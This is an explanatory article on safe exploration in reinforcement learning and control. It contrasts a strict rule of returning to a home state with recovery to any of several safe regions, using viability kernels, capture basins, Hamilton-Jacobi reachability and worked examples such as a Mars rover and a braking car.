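# Recovery to Any of Several Safe Regions Instead of a Single Home State

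## The rule that an agent must be able to return to its starting state

An agent that learns by trial and error, such as a robot finding its way over unfamiliar ground, can make mistakes it cannot undo. Recovery rules limit this danger by allowing only behaviour that leaves a way back to somewhere safe. A strict rule requires that the agent be able to return to one particular place, usually its starting point. A weaker rule requires only that it be able to reach one of several regions where it could remain without coming to harm. The strict rule comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, while many of the methods for the weaker one come from control engineering, the field that produced autopilots and cruise control.

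### Why learning agents get stuck

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where a rover is and which way it faces. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in that state. For each state and action, the model gives a reward and the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* picks an action in each state, and *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) compares it to a feedback controller. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include whatever affects the future, such as speed or remaining fuel.

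A Markov decision process is *ergodic* if, from any state, some policy leads to any other state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The word has other meanings, which causes some confusion. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) mostly applies it to rewards. A reward process is ergodic if one agent's average over a very long time equals the average over very many agents at a single moment.

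States that an agent cannot leave connect the two meanings. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and runs through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, permanently ending its earnings. The detour takes 20 steps and avoids this risk. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it has only about a 37% chance of surviving its first hundred trips.

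Many exploration algorithms do not account for this problem. They add a reward bonus for visiting poorly known states and then plan, so the agent heads for whatever it has seen least. Their guarantees of efficient learning assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can always get back and exploring loses it only time. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash, and a skier who drops into a valley without a lift has no way back up. What counts as irreversible also depends on the agent's means. In Dai's example, an agent with only some glue cannot restore a dropped glass.

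### The 2012 rule

Moldovan and Abbeel kept the exploration algorithms and restricted the policies among which they may choose. Their rule needs a *home state* $s_0$, normally the start, and a *safety level* δ, the probability of successful return that the user demands. It also needs a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work, since an exploring agent does not yet know the terrain. At some *recall time* $T$ an operator calls the agent back, perhaps because fuel is running low. The agent then drops its outbound policy $\pi_o$ and switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

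$$E_\beta\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\,E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\big] \ge \delta .$$

In the formula, $B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the agent ever gets home and 0 otherwise, so the innermost term is the probability of getting home from $S_T$, the agent's state when it is recalled. The next expectation averages over the possible values of $S_T$, and the outermost averages over the possible worlds $P$ in the belief β. In an ergodic world, the rule excludes no policy at any safety level.

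The rule requires a probability of return rather than certainty because there is almost always a tiny chance that bad luck will break the machine. For convenience, the recall time is random, with an exponential distribution, and it averages a thousand steps in the paper's Mars simulation. Since the formula averages over recall times, a policy can be δ-safe and still eventually lead to a place with no way back, provided that the recall is likely enough to come before the agent gets there.

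The rule is stricter than it looks because one return policy has to work in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent knows that a way home exists, but not whether it is the upper or the lower road, and the wrong choice is fatal. Each possible world has a return policy that works, but the agent cannot tell which one to use. Moldovan and Abbeel count such a trip as unsafe, which seems right.

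Applying the rule exactly is hard. Moldovan and Abbeel state a theorem that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists for a given home state, recall time and belief is NP-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as Sudoku. A method that solved all cases quickly would show that P equals NP. According to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, but the question was still publicly open in late November 2026.

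The proof represents a logic puzzle called 3SAT as a journey. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each of which can be made true in three ways, and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. In the journey, the agent leaves home and must return through one gate per clause. Each gate has three doors, and each door opens only if its variable has the right value, but the agent does not know the variables' values. A route home has some chance of working exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The agent may also stay at home, which is trivially safe, so the hard problem is judging whether a particular outing is safe. The difficulty comes from the agent's uncertainty about its environment. When the transition probabilities are known, finding the best way home is a standard planning problem that computers solve efficiently.

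Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter, computable test. It replaces the whole belief with one average world and subtracts a penalty wherever the belief leaves a move's outcome uncertain. The penalty ensures that the computed chance of return never exceeds the true chance under the belief. The algorithm first finds the policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the best exploration policy whose average chance of return, by this estimate, is at least δ. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies fail the test. In their terrain experiments, the penalty was about twice as large as it needed to be, so the agent rejected some trips that the original rule would have allowed.

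### The Mars simulation

Moldovan and Abbeel's main test used a simulated rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover could stand on slopes of 45 degrees but climb only about 5 degrees without slipping, so the simulated rover could move to a neighbouring square if the way there was no steeper than 45 degrees down or 5 degrees up. It started with a rough height map from orbit and refined it by looking around, though its measurements grew noisier with distance. Each run lasted 15,000 time steps. Moldovan and Abbeel scored the rover by how much it reduced the height map's entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

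| Safety level δ | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| .98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| .90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| .70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The unconstrained rover promptly got stuck in a crater and learned the least. The rover at .98 learned more than twice as much, and the one at .70 about eleven times as much. Exploration at a level of 1.0, or full certainty, was not possible on this terrain. When the .98 constraint was applied to the average world without the penalty for uncertainty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

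These 2012 results come from a single patch of ground, with one score per safety level. The broader finding has somewhat more support, because the safety constraint also raised the share of squares explored in randomly generated grid worlds. But the Mars scores measure knowledge gained, not how often the rover could have returned. A safety level of .70 allows up to three in ten recalls to fail, a risk few rover operators would accept.

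### What the rule forbids

A car is at the top of a snowy lane that leads down to a village with a level car park, where the car could safely stay all winter. It can brake well enough to get down safely but doesn't have the grip to climb back up. If the top of the lane is the home state, a policy that drives down and stays there soon has no chance of return, so the rule forbids it at any useful safety level. The rule would forbid driving into a ditch for the same reason. It measures only whether the car can return to one point, so it doesn't distinguish a good place to stop from a bad one if the car can't return from either. Dai makes a related point about irreversible changes in general, noting that people often want cream mixed into their coffee even though nobody can unmix it.

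Researchers loosened the rule in stages. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) replaced the single home state with a growing set of states. Its algorithm visits a state only if it can safely return from there to states it had already established as safe. Control engineers were already defining safety by regions, and Moldovan and Abbeel used a small counterexample to argue against this practice.

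The weaker rule drops the link to the start entirely. At every moment, some policy must be able to take the agent, without failing on the way, to at least one of several safe regions, which need not be the one it came from. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a form of this rule already in use, in which a filter on the controller's commands checks that a backup trajectory still exists into some local region where the system can stay. For many robots, the backup amounts to slowing down, according to *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026). Under this rule, the car may drive down to the village, provided someone has accepted the car park as a safe region.

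### What makes a region safe

The *failure set* contains the states that the agent must never enter, such as those in which a car is touching a wall. The *constraint set* contains all other states. Engineers often describe both sets with one function $c$ of the state $x$, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The constraint set is then the set of states where $c(x) \ge 0$, and the failure set is the set where $c(x) < 0$.

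A set $S$ is *controlled invariant* if the agent can always choose to stay in it. When time runs in steps and $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows from taking action $u$ in state $x$, this means that

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is an available action } u \text{ with } f(x,u) \in S .$$

The agent can repeat the choice at each step, so it can remain in $S$ forever. For systems subject to wind or other disturbances, a stronger, robust version of the definition requires that the agent can stay in $S$ under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. A set can be a single state with an action that leads back to it, such as a parked car with the handbrake on.

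A *safe region* is a controlled invariant set that lies inside the constraint set and that somebody has accepted as a place to recover to. Whether to accept a region depends as much on what the agent is meant to do as on physics. The unconstrained rover may well have been able to sit undamaged for years on the crater floor that trapped it, but somebody who wants the rover to keep exploring would not accept the crater as a safe region.

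Terms and symbols vary between papers in ways that can mislead readers. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "safe states" for all states outside the failure set, though it notes that some of them lead inevitably to failure. It also uses δ for the permitted chance of failure, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel use it for the required chance of success. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reserves "safe set" for controlled invariant sets inside the constraint set.

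An agent outside the failure set may still be unable to avoid failure. For example, a vehicle moving straight towards a wall at speed $v$, with a maximum deceleration of $a$, needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. If its distance from the wall, $p$, is less than this, it will hit the wall. At 20 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 25 metres. If it is 15 metres from the wall, it is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall at more than 12 metres per second. Roboticists call such situations *inevitable collision states*.

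The constraint set is therefore seldom controlled invariant, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) makes the same point about control systems generally. Removing the states from which a violation is unavoidable leaves the viability kernel, the largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. A simple distance rule such as "at least two metres from the wall" does not define a controlled invariant set, because a car at exactly two metres and still rolling forward will break the rule whatever the driver does. The set becomes controlled invariant if the rule also requires the car to be standing still.

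Whether a set of states is controlled invariant also depends on which variables the model tracks. In a model that tracks only position and speed, a helicopter can hover in clear air forever. Once the model includes fuel, every hover ends, so no set of hovering states is controlled invariant. The helicopter can still stay on the ground indefinitely with its engine off.

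## Computing the states from which some safe region can be reached

Once somebody has accepted a list of safe regions, the remaining task is to find the other states from which the agent can still reach one. In a small model, a computer can find these states exactly with a short procedure. A closely related procedure finds a larger set, the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, whether or not it reaches a listed region. Engineers also use both procedures for cars and aircraft, but the amount of computation grows so fast with each added variable that they are practical only for simple models.

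### Definitions from viability theory

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how systems such as ecosystems, economies and machines can stay within limits. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, defines both sets for any system that has a constraint set and a target. Let $K$ be the constraint set, and let the target $S$ be all the listed safe regions taken together. At each step the agent chooses an action $u_n$, which takes it from state $x_n$ to $x_{n+1}=f(x_n,u_n)$. The *viability kernel* contains the states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever:

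$$\mathrm{Viab}(K)=\{x_0 : \text{for some actions, } x_n\in K \text{ for every } n\ge 0\}.$$

The *recoverable set*, which Aubin calls a capture basin, contains the states from which some choice of actions takes the agent into a safe region without failing on the way:

$$\mathrm{Capt}(K,S)=\{x_0 : \text{for some actions and some } N\ge 0,\; x_N\in S \text{ and } x_n\in K \text{ for every } n\le N\}.$$

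The trip may take any finite number of steps. Both definitions require only that at least one course of action succeeds, so an agent that chooses badly may still fail. Aubin also defines stricter versions in which every possible course must succeed, which suit influences the agent does not control, such as wind.

### An example with ten states

Suppose an agent moves between ten states. H is the home state and F is the failure state. The safe regions are three single states, H, B and C, and the agent can stay in each of them indefinitely.

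| State | Available moves | Can return to H | Can reach H or B | Can reach H, B or C | Can avoid F forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | stay, 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | H, 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | B, 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B | stay, 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | C, L | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | stay | no | no | yes | yes |
| L | M | no | no | no | yes |
| M | L, 4 | no | no | no | yes |
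| 4 | F | no | no | no | no |
| F | none | no | no | no | no |
| Number of states | | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Nine of the ten states are not failures, but the agent can return home from only two of them. Listing B as a second safe region raises the number of acceptable states to four, and listing C raises it to six. The viability kernel has eight states because it also includes L and M, and an agent can move back and forth between them forever.

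### Growing one set and shrinking the other

Patrick Saint-Pierre devised algorithms that compute both sets, according to Aubin. The recoverable set grows backward from the safe regions. The algorithm starts with $R_0=S$, and each pass adds every state that has a move into the current set:

$$R_{n+1}=R_n\cup\{x\in K : f(x,u)\in R_n \text{ for some action } u\}.$$

The computation stops when a pass adds no states. In the example, $R_0$ is {H, B, C}. The first pass adds 1, 2, and 3, which have moves to H, B, and C respectively. The second pass adds nothing, since L leads only to M, and M leads only to L or 4. The result is the six states in the table.

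If C were the only safe region, the set would take longer to grow, with successive passes adding 3, then 2, then 1 and B together, and finally H. If a state joins on pass $n$, the agent needs at least $n$ moves to reach safety from it. The agent can get there in $n$ moves by always moving to a state that joined one pass earlier.

The viability kernel shrinks from the constraint set. The algorithm starts with $K_0=K$, and each pass keeps only the states that have a move to another surviving state, or a way to stay put:

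$$K_{n+1}=\{x\in K_n : f(x,u)\in K_n \text{ for some action } u\}.$$

In the example, $K_0$ contains the nine states that have not failed. The first pass deletes state 4, whose only move leads to F. M loses its move to state 4 but keeps its move to L, which is enough for it to remain. The second pass deletes nothing, so eight states remain.

One deletion can also cause others. If the agent could not go from M back to L, deleting 4 would leave M with no move to a surviving state, so the second pass would delete M and the third would delete L. State 3 would survive because it has a move to C, and the kernel would contain the same six states as the recoverable set.

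After $n$ passes, the shrinking set contains exactly the states from which the agent can survive at least $n$ more steps. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes that once the set stops changing, it is the viability kernel. The set must stop changing in a finite model, because every pass except the last deletes at least one state. With infinitely many states, the deletions may never end.

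In an example from Aubin, the state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and at each step the agent can change it to $3x$ or $3(1-x)$. Both moves lead from the middle third of the interval to a number above 1, which counts as failure. The first pass therefore deletes the middle third, the second deletes the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The points that are never deleted form the Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but a total length of zero. After ten passes, the remaining pieces still have a total length of about 0.017, but the agent will eventually fail from almost every point in them.

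An engineer who runs out of time can stop the growing algorithm early and still trust every state it has added, because each has a known route to safety. If the shrinking algorithm is stopped early, its set may still contain unsafe states. The car in the earlier example, 15 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, hits the wall after about 0.92 seconds even with full braking. With time steps of a tenth of a second, the shrinking algorithm deletes this state only on its tenth pass, so an engineer who stopped after nine would treat the car as safe.

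### When the sets coincide

If home is on the list of safe regions, every state from which the agent can return home is recoverable. The weaker rule then adds no states if the agent can get home from everywhere in the other listed regions, because whenever it can reach one of them, it can also continue home. In the example, it cannot get home from B, since 2 leads only back to B or on to 3. If 2 also had a move to 1, the agent could return home from both 2 and B, and listing B would add no recoverable states.

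The recoverable set lies inside the viability kernel because an agent that reaches a safe region can stay there. Mullier, Chapoutot and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2016), in *Viability kernel computation*, state that, in general, a target's capture basin lies inside the kernel if the target does. This condition matters when people choose the safe regions. If somebody mistakenly listed state 4 as a safe region, the growing algorithm would immediately count it as recoverable, although an agent there fails at the next step.

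One of Aubin's lemmas shows when the recoverable set fills the whole kernel. For a target made of safe regions, it gives

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K)=\mathrm{Capt}(K,S)\cup\mathrm{Viab}(K\setminus S),$$

where $K\setminus S$ is the constraint set with the safe regions taken out. In words, an agent that can survive forever can either reach a listed region or survive forever without entering one. For some states both are true. From 1, for instance, the agent can go home, or it can go through 2 and 3 into the loop between L and M. The recoverable set and the kernel are equal exactly when the agent can reach a listed region from every state where it could survive without one. L and M break this condition in the example.

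The sets are also equal if the agent cannot survive forever outside the listed regions. This is true of the helicopter with limited fuel, provided the list contains every place where it could safely stay on the ground.

In a finite model, accepting more safe regions can always make the recoverable set equal the kernel. An agent that survives forever in a finite number of states must eventually revisit one, so every surviving path leads into a loop. Each such loop is a controlled invariant set, and if people accepted all of them as safe regions, every state in the kernel would be recoverable. In the example, accepting the loop between L and M would be enough.

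Accepting more safe regions does not help an agent in state 4. It has not yet failed, but it has no move that avoids failure. The mathematician Henri Poincaré called the set of all such states the *shadow* of the constraint set. The braking car 15 metres from the wall is also in the shadow.

### Survival without arrival

The recovery rule requires the agent only to keep a safe region within reach, not to go to one, so an agent that obeys it may shuttle between H and 1 forever. Choosing between the recoverable set and the kernel therefore means choosing which moves to forbid. Aubin's *regulation map* gives the permitted moves for each state, which are those that keep the agent inside the chosen set. If the set is the kernel, an agent in 3 may go to C or L, and the rule restricts it only in M, where it must go back to L. If the set is the recoverable set, an agent in 3 must go to C. Under the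 strict rule about returning home, an agent in 1 may not go to 2.

The main drawback of requiring that a safe region be reachable is that it excludes places where the agent would have been fine. If L and M were the two ends of a patrol route, the rule would stop a robot from doing its job even though the job never leads to failure. Somebody would have to notice this and add the route to the list of safe regions.

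There are good reasons to think carefully before adding such a loop. An agent in C has no move that leads to failure, whereas an agent going back and forth between L and M must choose correctly every time it is in M. If it slipped once in a thousand visits on average, it would more likely than not fail within a thousand visits. The viability kernel includes both C and M without reflecting this difference in risk, because membership depends only on whether a way to survive exists.

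Checking that a system reaches a safe region is also easier than checking that it stays within its limits forever. Aubin points out that a computer can simulate only a finite number of steps, so no simulation can show directly that the system will never leave those limits. A simulated car that has circled a track for an hour may still leave it a minute later. But if the simulation ends in a region where the car is already known to be able to stay, nothing after that point needs checking. Somebody still has to prove that the car can stay in the region, but the region may be as simple as a car park where the car stands with its handbrake on.

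These arguments support using the recoverable set for machines whose safe regions people can list fairly completely. Survival is a more natural aim for a system like a fishery, which has no separate safe region to retreat to and has to stay within its limits while it keeps running.

### Continuous systems

The position and speed of a car vary continuously, so nobody can list its states one by one. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, named after equations from nineteenth-century mechanics, replaces the sets with functions whose sign shows which states belong. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain the method for avoiding failure. It begins with the function $c$ that describes the constraint set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The *value function* is then

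$$V(x)=\sup_{\mathbf u}\;\min_{\tau\ge 0}\;c(\mathbf x(\tau)),$$

where $\mathbf x(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ if the system starts at $x$ and follows the control signal $\mathbf u$. The minimum picks out the most dangerous moment of the journey, and the supremum, written sup, is the best result that any control signal can achieve. If $c$ is a distance, $V$ is how much room the car has left at its closest approach under the best possible driving. The viability kernel is the set of states where $V(x)\ge 0$.

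For the car heading straight for a wall, the value function is $V=p-v^2/(2a)$, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With a stopping distance of 25 metres, a car 30 metres from the wall has a value of 5 and is in the kernel, while a car 15 metres away has a value of −10 and is not.

Such neat formulas are rare, so computers usually find $V$ by solving an equation. Let $V(x,t)$ be the value when only the next $t$ seconds count, and let $f(x,u)$ now be the rate at which the state changes. Wang and colleagues give the equation as

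$$\min\Big\{-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u \nabla V\cdot f(x,u),\;\; c(x)-V(x,t)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,0)=c(x).$$

The term $c(x)-V(x,t)$ is never negative, because the worst moment of a journey is at least as bad as its first moment. The term with the maximum is the fastest rate at which any action can raise the value as the system moves, and the action that achieves this rate is the safest one. For the car, the safest action is full braking. The distance to the wall and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate, so the value stays constant.

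The calculation starts with a horizon of zero and extends it, which is the continuous version of deleting states pass by pass. For many systems, the value stops changing once the horizon is long enough. Solving for this final value directly by setting the time derivative to zero is unreliable because the resulting equation has false solutions, such as any constant below the lowest value of $c$. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a discount factor in the value function.

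The recoverable set needs a second function, $g$, that is nonnegative exactly on the safe regions. With several regions, each described by its own function $g_i$, $g$ is simply the largest of the $g_i$. The value function for reaching a target while avoiding failure is

$$W(x)=\sup_{\mathbf u}\;\max_{s\ge 0}\;\min\Big\{g(\mathbf x(s)),\;\min_{0\le\tau\le s}c(\mathbf x(\tau))\Big\}.$$

Here $s$ is a possible arrival time. The expression in braces is nonnegative only if the system is in a safe region at time $s$ and has not failed before then. If some control signal achieves this, $W(x)\ge 0$ and the state is recoverable. *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* (2025) gives the same function with the signs reversed and adds a deadline for arrival and an adversarial disturbance.

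Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute this function with a simple correction after each time step. With the signs used here, it is

$$W\leftarrow\max\{g,\;\min\{c,\;W\}\}.$$

Taking the minimum with $c$ rules out failed states, and taking the maximum with $g$ puts the safe regions back in. The growing algorithm for the ten-state example does the same with sets. If $c$ and $g$ are 1 on their sets and −1 elsewhere, and each step gives every state the best value among its possible next states, the correction reproduces that algorithm exactly.

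Adding more safe regions therefore changes $g$ but does not require a separate computation for each region. Weekly and Bayen similarly used a single computation to find which of six simulated quadcopters could reach each part of a 20 km by 20 km area first in changing winds. The amount of computation did not depend on the number of aircraft, and the resulting labels agreed with those from separate computations 99.5% of the time. The same kind of labelling could show an agent which of several safe regions it can reach soonest.

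### The cost of a grid

To solve these equations, a computer normally stores the value function at the points of a grid. With $M$ points for each of $n$ state variables, the grid has $M^n$ points. The table shows how much memory this takes with 100 points per variable and four bytes per point.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 40 kB |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
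| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |
| 12 | 1 trillion trillion | 4 trillion TB |

The simplified racing car that Wang and colleagues use as their running example has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. A standard model of a drone has twelve, for position and orientation in three dimensions and the rates at which all six change. A grid with 101 points for each of 45 variables would have about $10^{90}$ points, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

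Computing time grows in the same way. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), it is proportional to the length of the time horizon but exponential in the number of continuous state variables. If the system also switches between modes, as a car does when it changes gear, computing time grows with the square of the number of modes. Halving the grid spacing in six variables multiplies the number of points by 64, and the time step usually must be halved as well to keep the calculation stable, so the work grows 128-fold.

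Faster computers have only slightly raised the number of variables this computation can handle. In 2011 Aubin warned that the tables become very large above four or five variables, and in October 2026 *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* put the practical limit at roughly five or six. At 100 points per variable, each additional variable multiplies the memory needed by 100, which offsets many years of hardware progress.

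*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that computing the value function for a three-variable car on a racetrack took more than 38 hours on a powerful workstation and produced a 719 MB file. The computation for a six-variable vehicle took more than 115 hours, even on a coarser grid. The controller using the six-variable result crashed before finishing a three-lap trial because the value function was too imprecise between the widely spaced grid points.

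Small problems can now be solved far faster than that. Weekly and Bayen's program for graphics processors solves a three-variable chase between two aircraft in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one in 16. A robot can therefore recompute its safe states while it moves, whereas most earlier systems computed them once in advance and could not respond if the wind or the obstacles changed. These times are not directly comparable with the 38 hours, because the four-variable grid had only about a million points, while the racetrack file could hold roughly a hundred million numbers or more. A million points gives 31 per variable, so over a range of 20 metres they would be two-thirds of a metre apart. With six variables, it would give only ten per variable.

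A coarse grid can also make the answer unsafe. The next state rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so Saint-Pierre's method counts a move as reaching any grid point close enough to its true endpoint. An unrecoverable state may then survive the deletions because it lies near a safe one. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that the computed kernel generally includes some points outside the true one, and that their share falls as the grid becomes finer. The result is guaranteed to approach the true kernel as the spacing goes to zero, but that does not ensure safety on a fixed grid. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) avoids the problem by computing bounds that err on the safe side at every grid resolution, so its test may reject some recoverable states but never accepts an unrecoverable one.

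Several methods are meant to avoid the exponential growth in computation. One splits a system into parts with fewer variables and combines the results. The combined value function can then be wrong in places, which He, Mariappan and colleagues call the leaking corner issue in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, replace the grid with random sampling, and other researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function. Both can handle more variables, but it is harder to guarantee that their answers are correct.

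A more modest approach tests only the agent's current state. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Alan and De Schutter, 2025) describes methods that simulate a fixed backup controller from that state. The state is recoverable if the simulated path enters a small region where the system can stay and does not fail on the way. The simulation follows a single path, so it needs no grid, and an additional variable adds little work. However, it finds only the states from which that particular controller succeeds. In the ten-state example, a backup controller that always went from 3 to L would never reach a safe region from 3, so the test would reject that state even though C is one move away.

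## How much freedom additional safe regions give

The benefit of adding a safe region depends on which other regions are listed. In the ten-state example, an agent can reach C from all six recoverable states, so once C is listed, adding H and B shortens some journeys but makes no more states recoverable. The benefit also depends on how much control the agent has over where it ends up.

### When the agent knows where every action leads

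In a known system without chance or disturbances, the recoverable set of several regions is simply the separate recoverable sets put together. For two regions A and B,

$$\mathrm{Capt}(K,A\cup B)=\mathrm{Capt}(K,A)\cup\mathrm{Capt}(K,B).$$

To prove this, suppose an agent can reach A or B without failing. Some sequence of actions then produces a single path that ends in A or in B, so the agent could also recover if that region were the only one on the list. Conversely, an agent that can recover when only one of the regions is listed can also recover when both are. Similarly, the continuous value function $W$ for the pair equals the larger of the two separate values at each state.

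Suppose that the agent can reach A from its current state, and that no state allows it to reach both A and B. Adding B to the list of safe regions then gives the agent no extra freedom. If it could move to a state from which B is reachable, it could already reach both regions from its current state, contradicting the assumption.

If the sets overlap, the agent may gain some freedom, but to use it the agent must give up the ability to reach A. When only A is on the list, the agent may already make any move that keeps A within reach, so the first move that adding B allows must put A out of reach. In the ten-state example, listing B lets the agent go from 1 to 2, and from 2 it can no longer get back to H.

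Viability kernels combine differently, because the kernel of two constraint sets together can contain states that are in neither set's own kernel. If the constraint set is L alone or M alone, its kernel is empty, because the only move leads to the other one, which is outside the set. If the constraint set contains both, the kernel does too, because the agent can go back and forth between them forever. This difference arises because a path to a safe region has to end in one region, whereas a path that only has to avoid failure can keep crossing from one area to another.

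Checking candidate regions one at a time can reject two regions even when an agent could stay within them combined. Suppose a delivery van may stop for at most an hour in each of two neighbouring bays. Separate checks would reject both bays because the van cannot stay in either, but the driver could remain in the two bays all day by switching between them. Merging regions that have each passed the check avoids this problem. If an agent can stay in A and can stay in B, it can stay in the two together by doing whatever keeps it in the region where it is.

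### When chance decides

A raft is drifting towards an island that splits a river, and its crew cannot steer well enough to choose a side. The current carries the raft left or right with equal probability. The left channel leads only to harbour A, and the right channel only to harbour B.

The crew's chance of recovery is .5 if only harbour A or only harbour B is listed, and 1 if both are. At any safety level above .5, the water upstream of the island is therefore unrecoverable for each harbour alone but recoverable for the pair. The earlier proof fails here because the crew's plan now produces two possible paths, which end in different harbours, instead of one.

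Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the best chances of reaching each region when it is the only target. The best chance $p$ of reaching at least one of them lies between two limits:

$$\max(p_A,p_B)\;\le\; p\;\le\;\min(1,\;p_A+p_B).$$

The lower limit holds because the agent can ignore one of the regions. The upper limit holds because, under any policy, the chance of reaching A or B is at most the chance of reaching A plus the chance of reaching B. The raft example reaches the upper limit. With more regions, the sum has more terms. For example, if the agent has at most a .2 chance of reaching each region, it needs at least five regions for a safety level of .98. The formula also covers the case without chance, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ can only be 0 or 1, and $p$ is 0 if both are 0.

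A second safe region can help even when the wind and current have no assigned probabilities. Engineers often require recovery to succeed in any wind or current within assumed limits. Under this requirement, a crew may be able to guarantee reaching one of two regions without being able to guarantee which one.

For this stricter requirement, the growing algorithm adds a state only if some action leads into the current set under every possible disturbance. It never adds the water upstream of the island when it starts from harbour A alone or harbour B alone, but it does when it starts from both. An engineer who computed a recoverable set for each harbour and then merged the results would miss this stretch of river, which is recoverable only because there are two harbours. The merged set would still be safe, but more restrictive than necessary.

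### The 2012 rule with several regions

Moldovan and Abbeel's rule needs only one change to allow several safe regions. Let $S$ again be all the listed regions taken together, and let $B_S$ equal 1 if the agent ever reaches any state in $S$, and 0 otherwise. An outbound policy is then δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

$$E_\beta\,E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\,E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_S]\,\big]\ge\delta .$$

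The state $s_0$ now marks only where the trip begins, and $S_T$ is still the agent's state when the operator recalls it. A failure must end the journey, so that an agent that crashes and then slides into a safe region does not count as recovered.

The return step remains an ordinary Markov decision process. Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent one point for being at home and let any further action there end the journey, so it can earn the point only once. Its expected score is then the probability that it gets home. For several regions, the agent earns the point in any state of $S$ instead. When the transition probabilities $p$ are known, the best chance of recovery $v$ satisfies

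$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

outside the safe regions, with $v=1$ inside them and $v=0$ after a failure. The agent has the same states and actions as before, and every state in a safe region has a known value from the start, so the larger target does not make the problem any harder.

A computer can solve the equation by setting all the unknown values to zero and updating them repeatedly. The starting point matters because the equation can have more than one solution. In the ten-state example, it holds whenever L and M have the same value between 0 and 1. Starting from zero gives the correct value of zero for both, since an agent in the loop has no chance of reaching a listed region.

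Choosing an outbound policy under uncertainty is still NP-hard in general. A single home state is a list of regions with one entry, so a method that quickly solved every problem with a list of regions would also quickly solve every problem in the 2012 paper. Adding a region may still make particular problems easy. For instance, if the agent can then recover with certainty from every state, every outbound policy meets the recovery requirement.

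Moldovan and Abbeel's computable test also carries over, but it can undervalue a second region. If $p_{s,a,s'}$ is the average probability, across the possible worlds, that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the test's penalty for uncertainty is a correction that is either zero or negative:

$$\sigma_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}E_\beta\big[\min(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-p_{s,a,s'})\big].$$

If the current carries the raft left or right at random and the crew knows the odds, then $P$ equals $p$ in every possible world and the correction is zero. The test correctly gives a recovery probability of 1.

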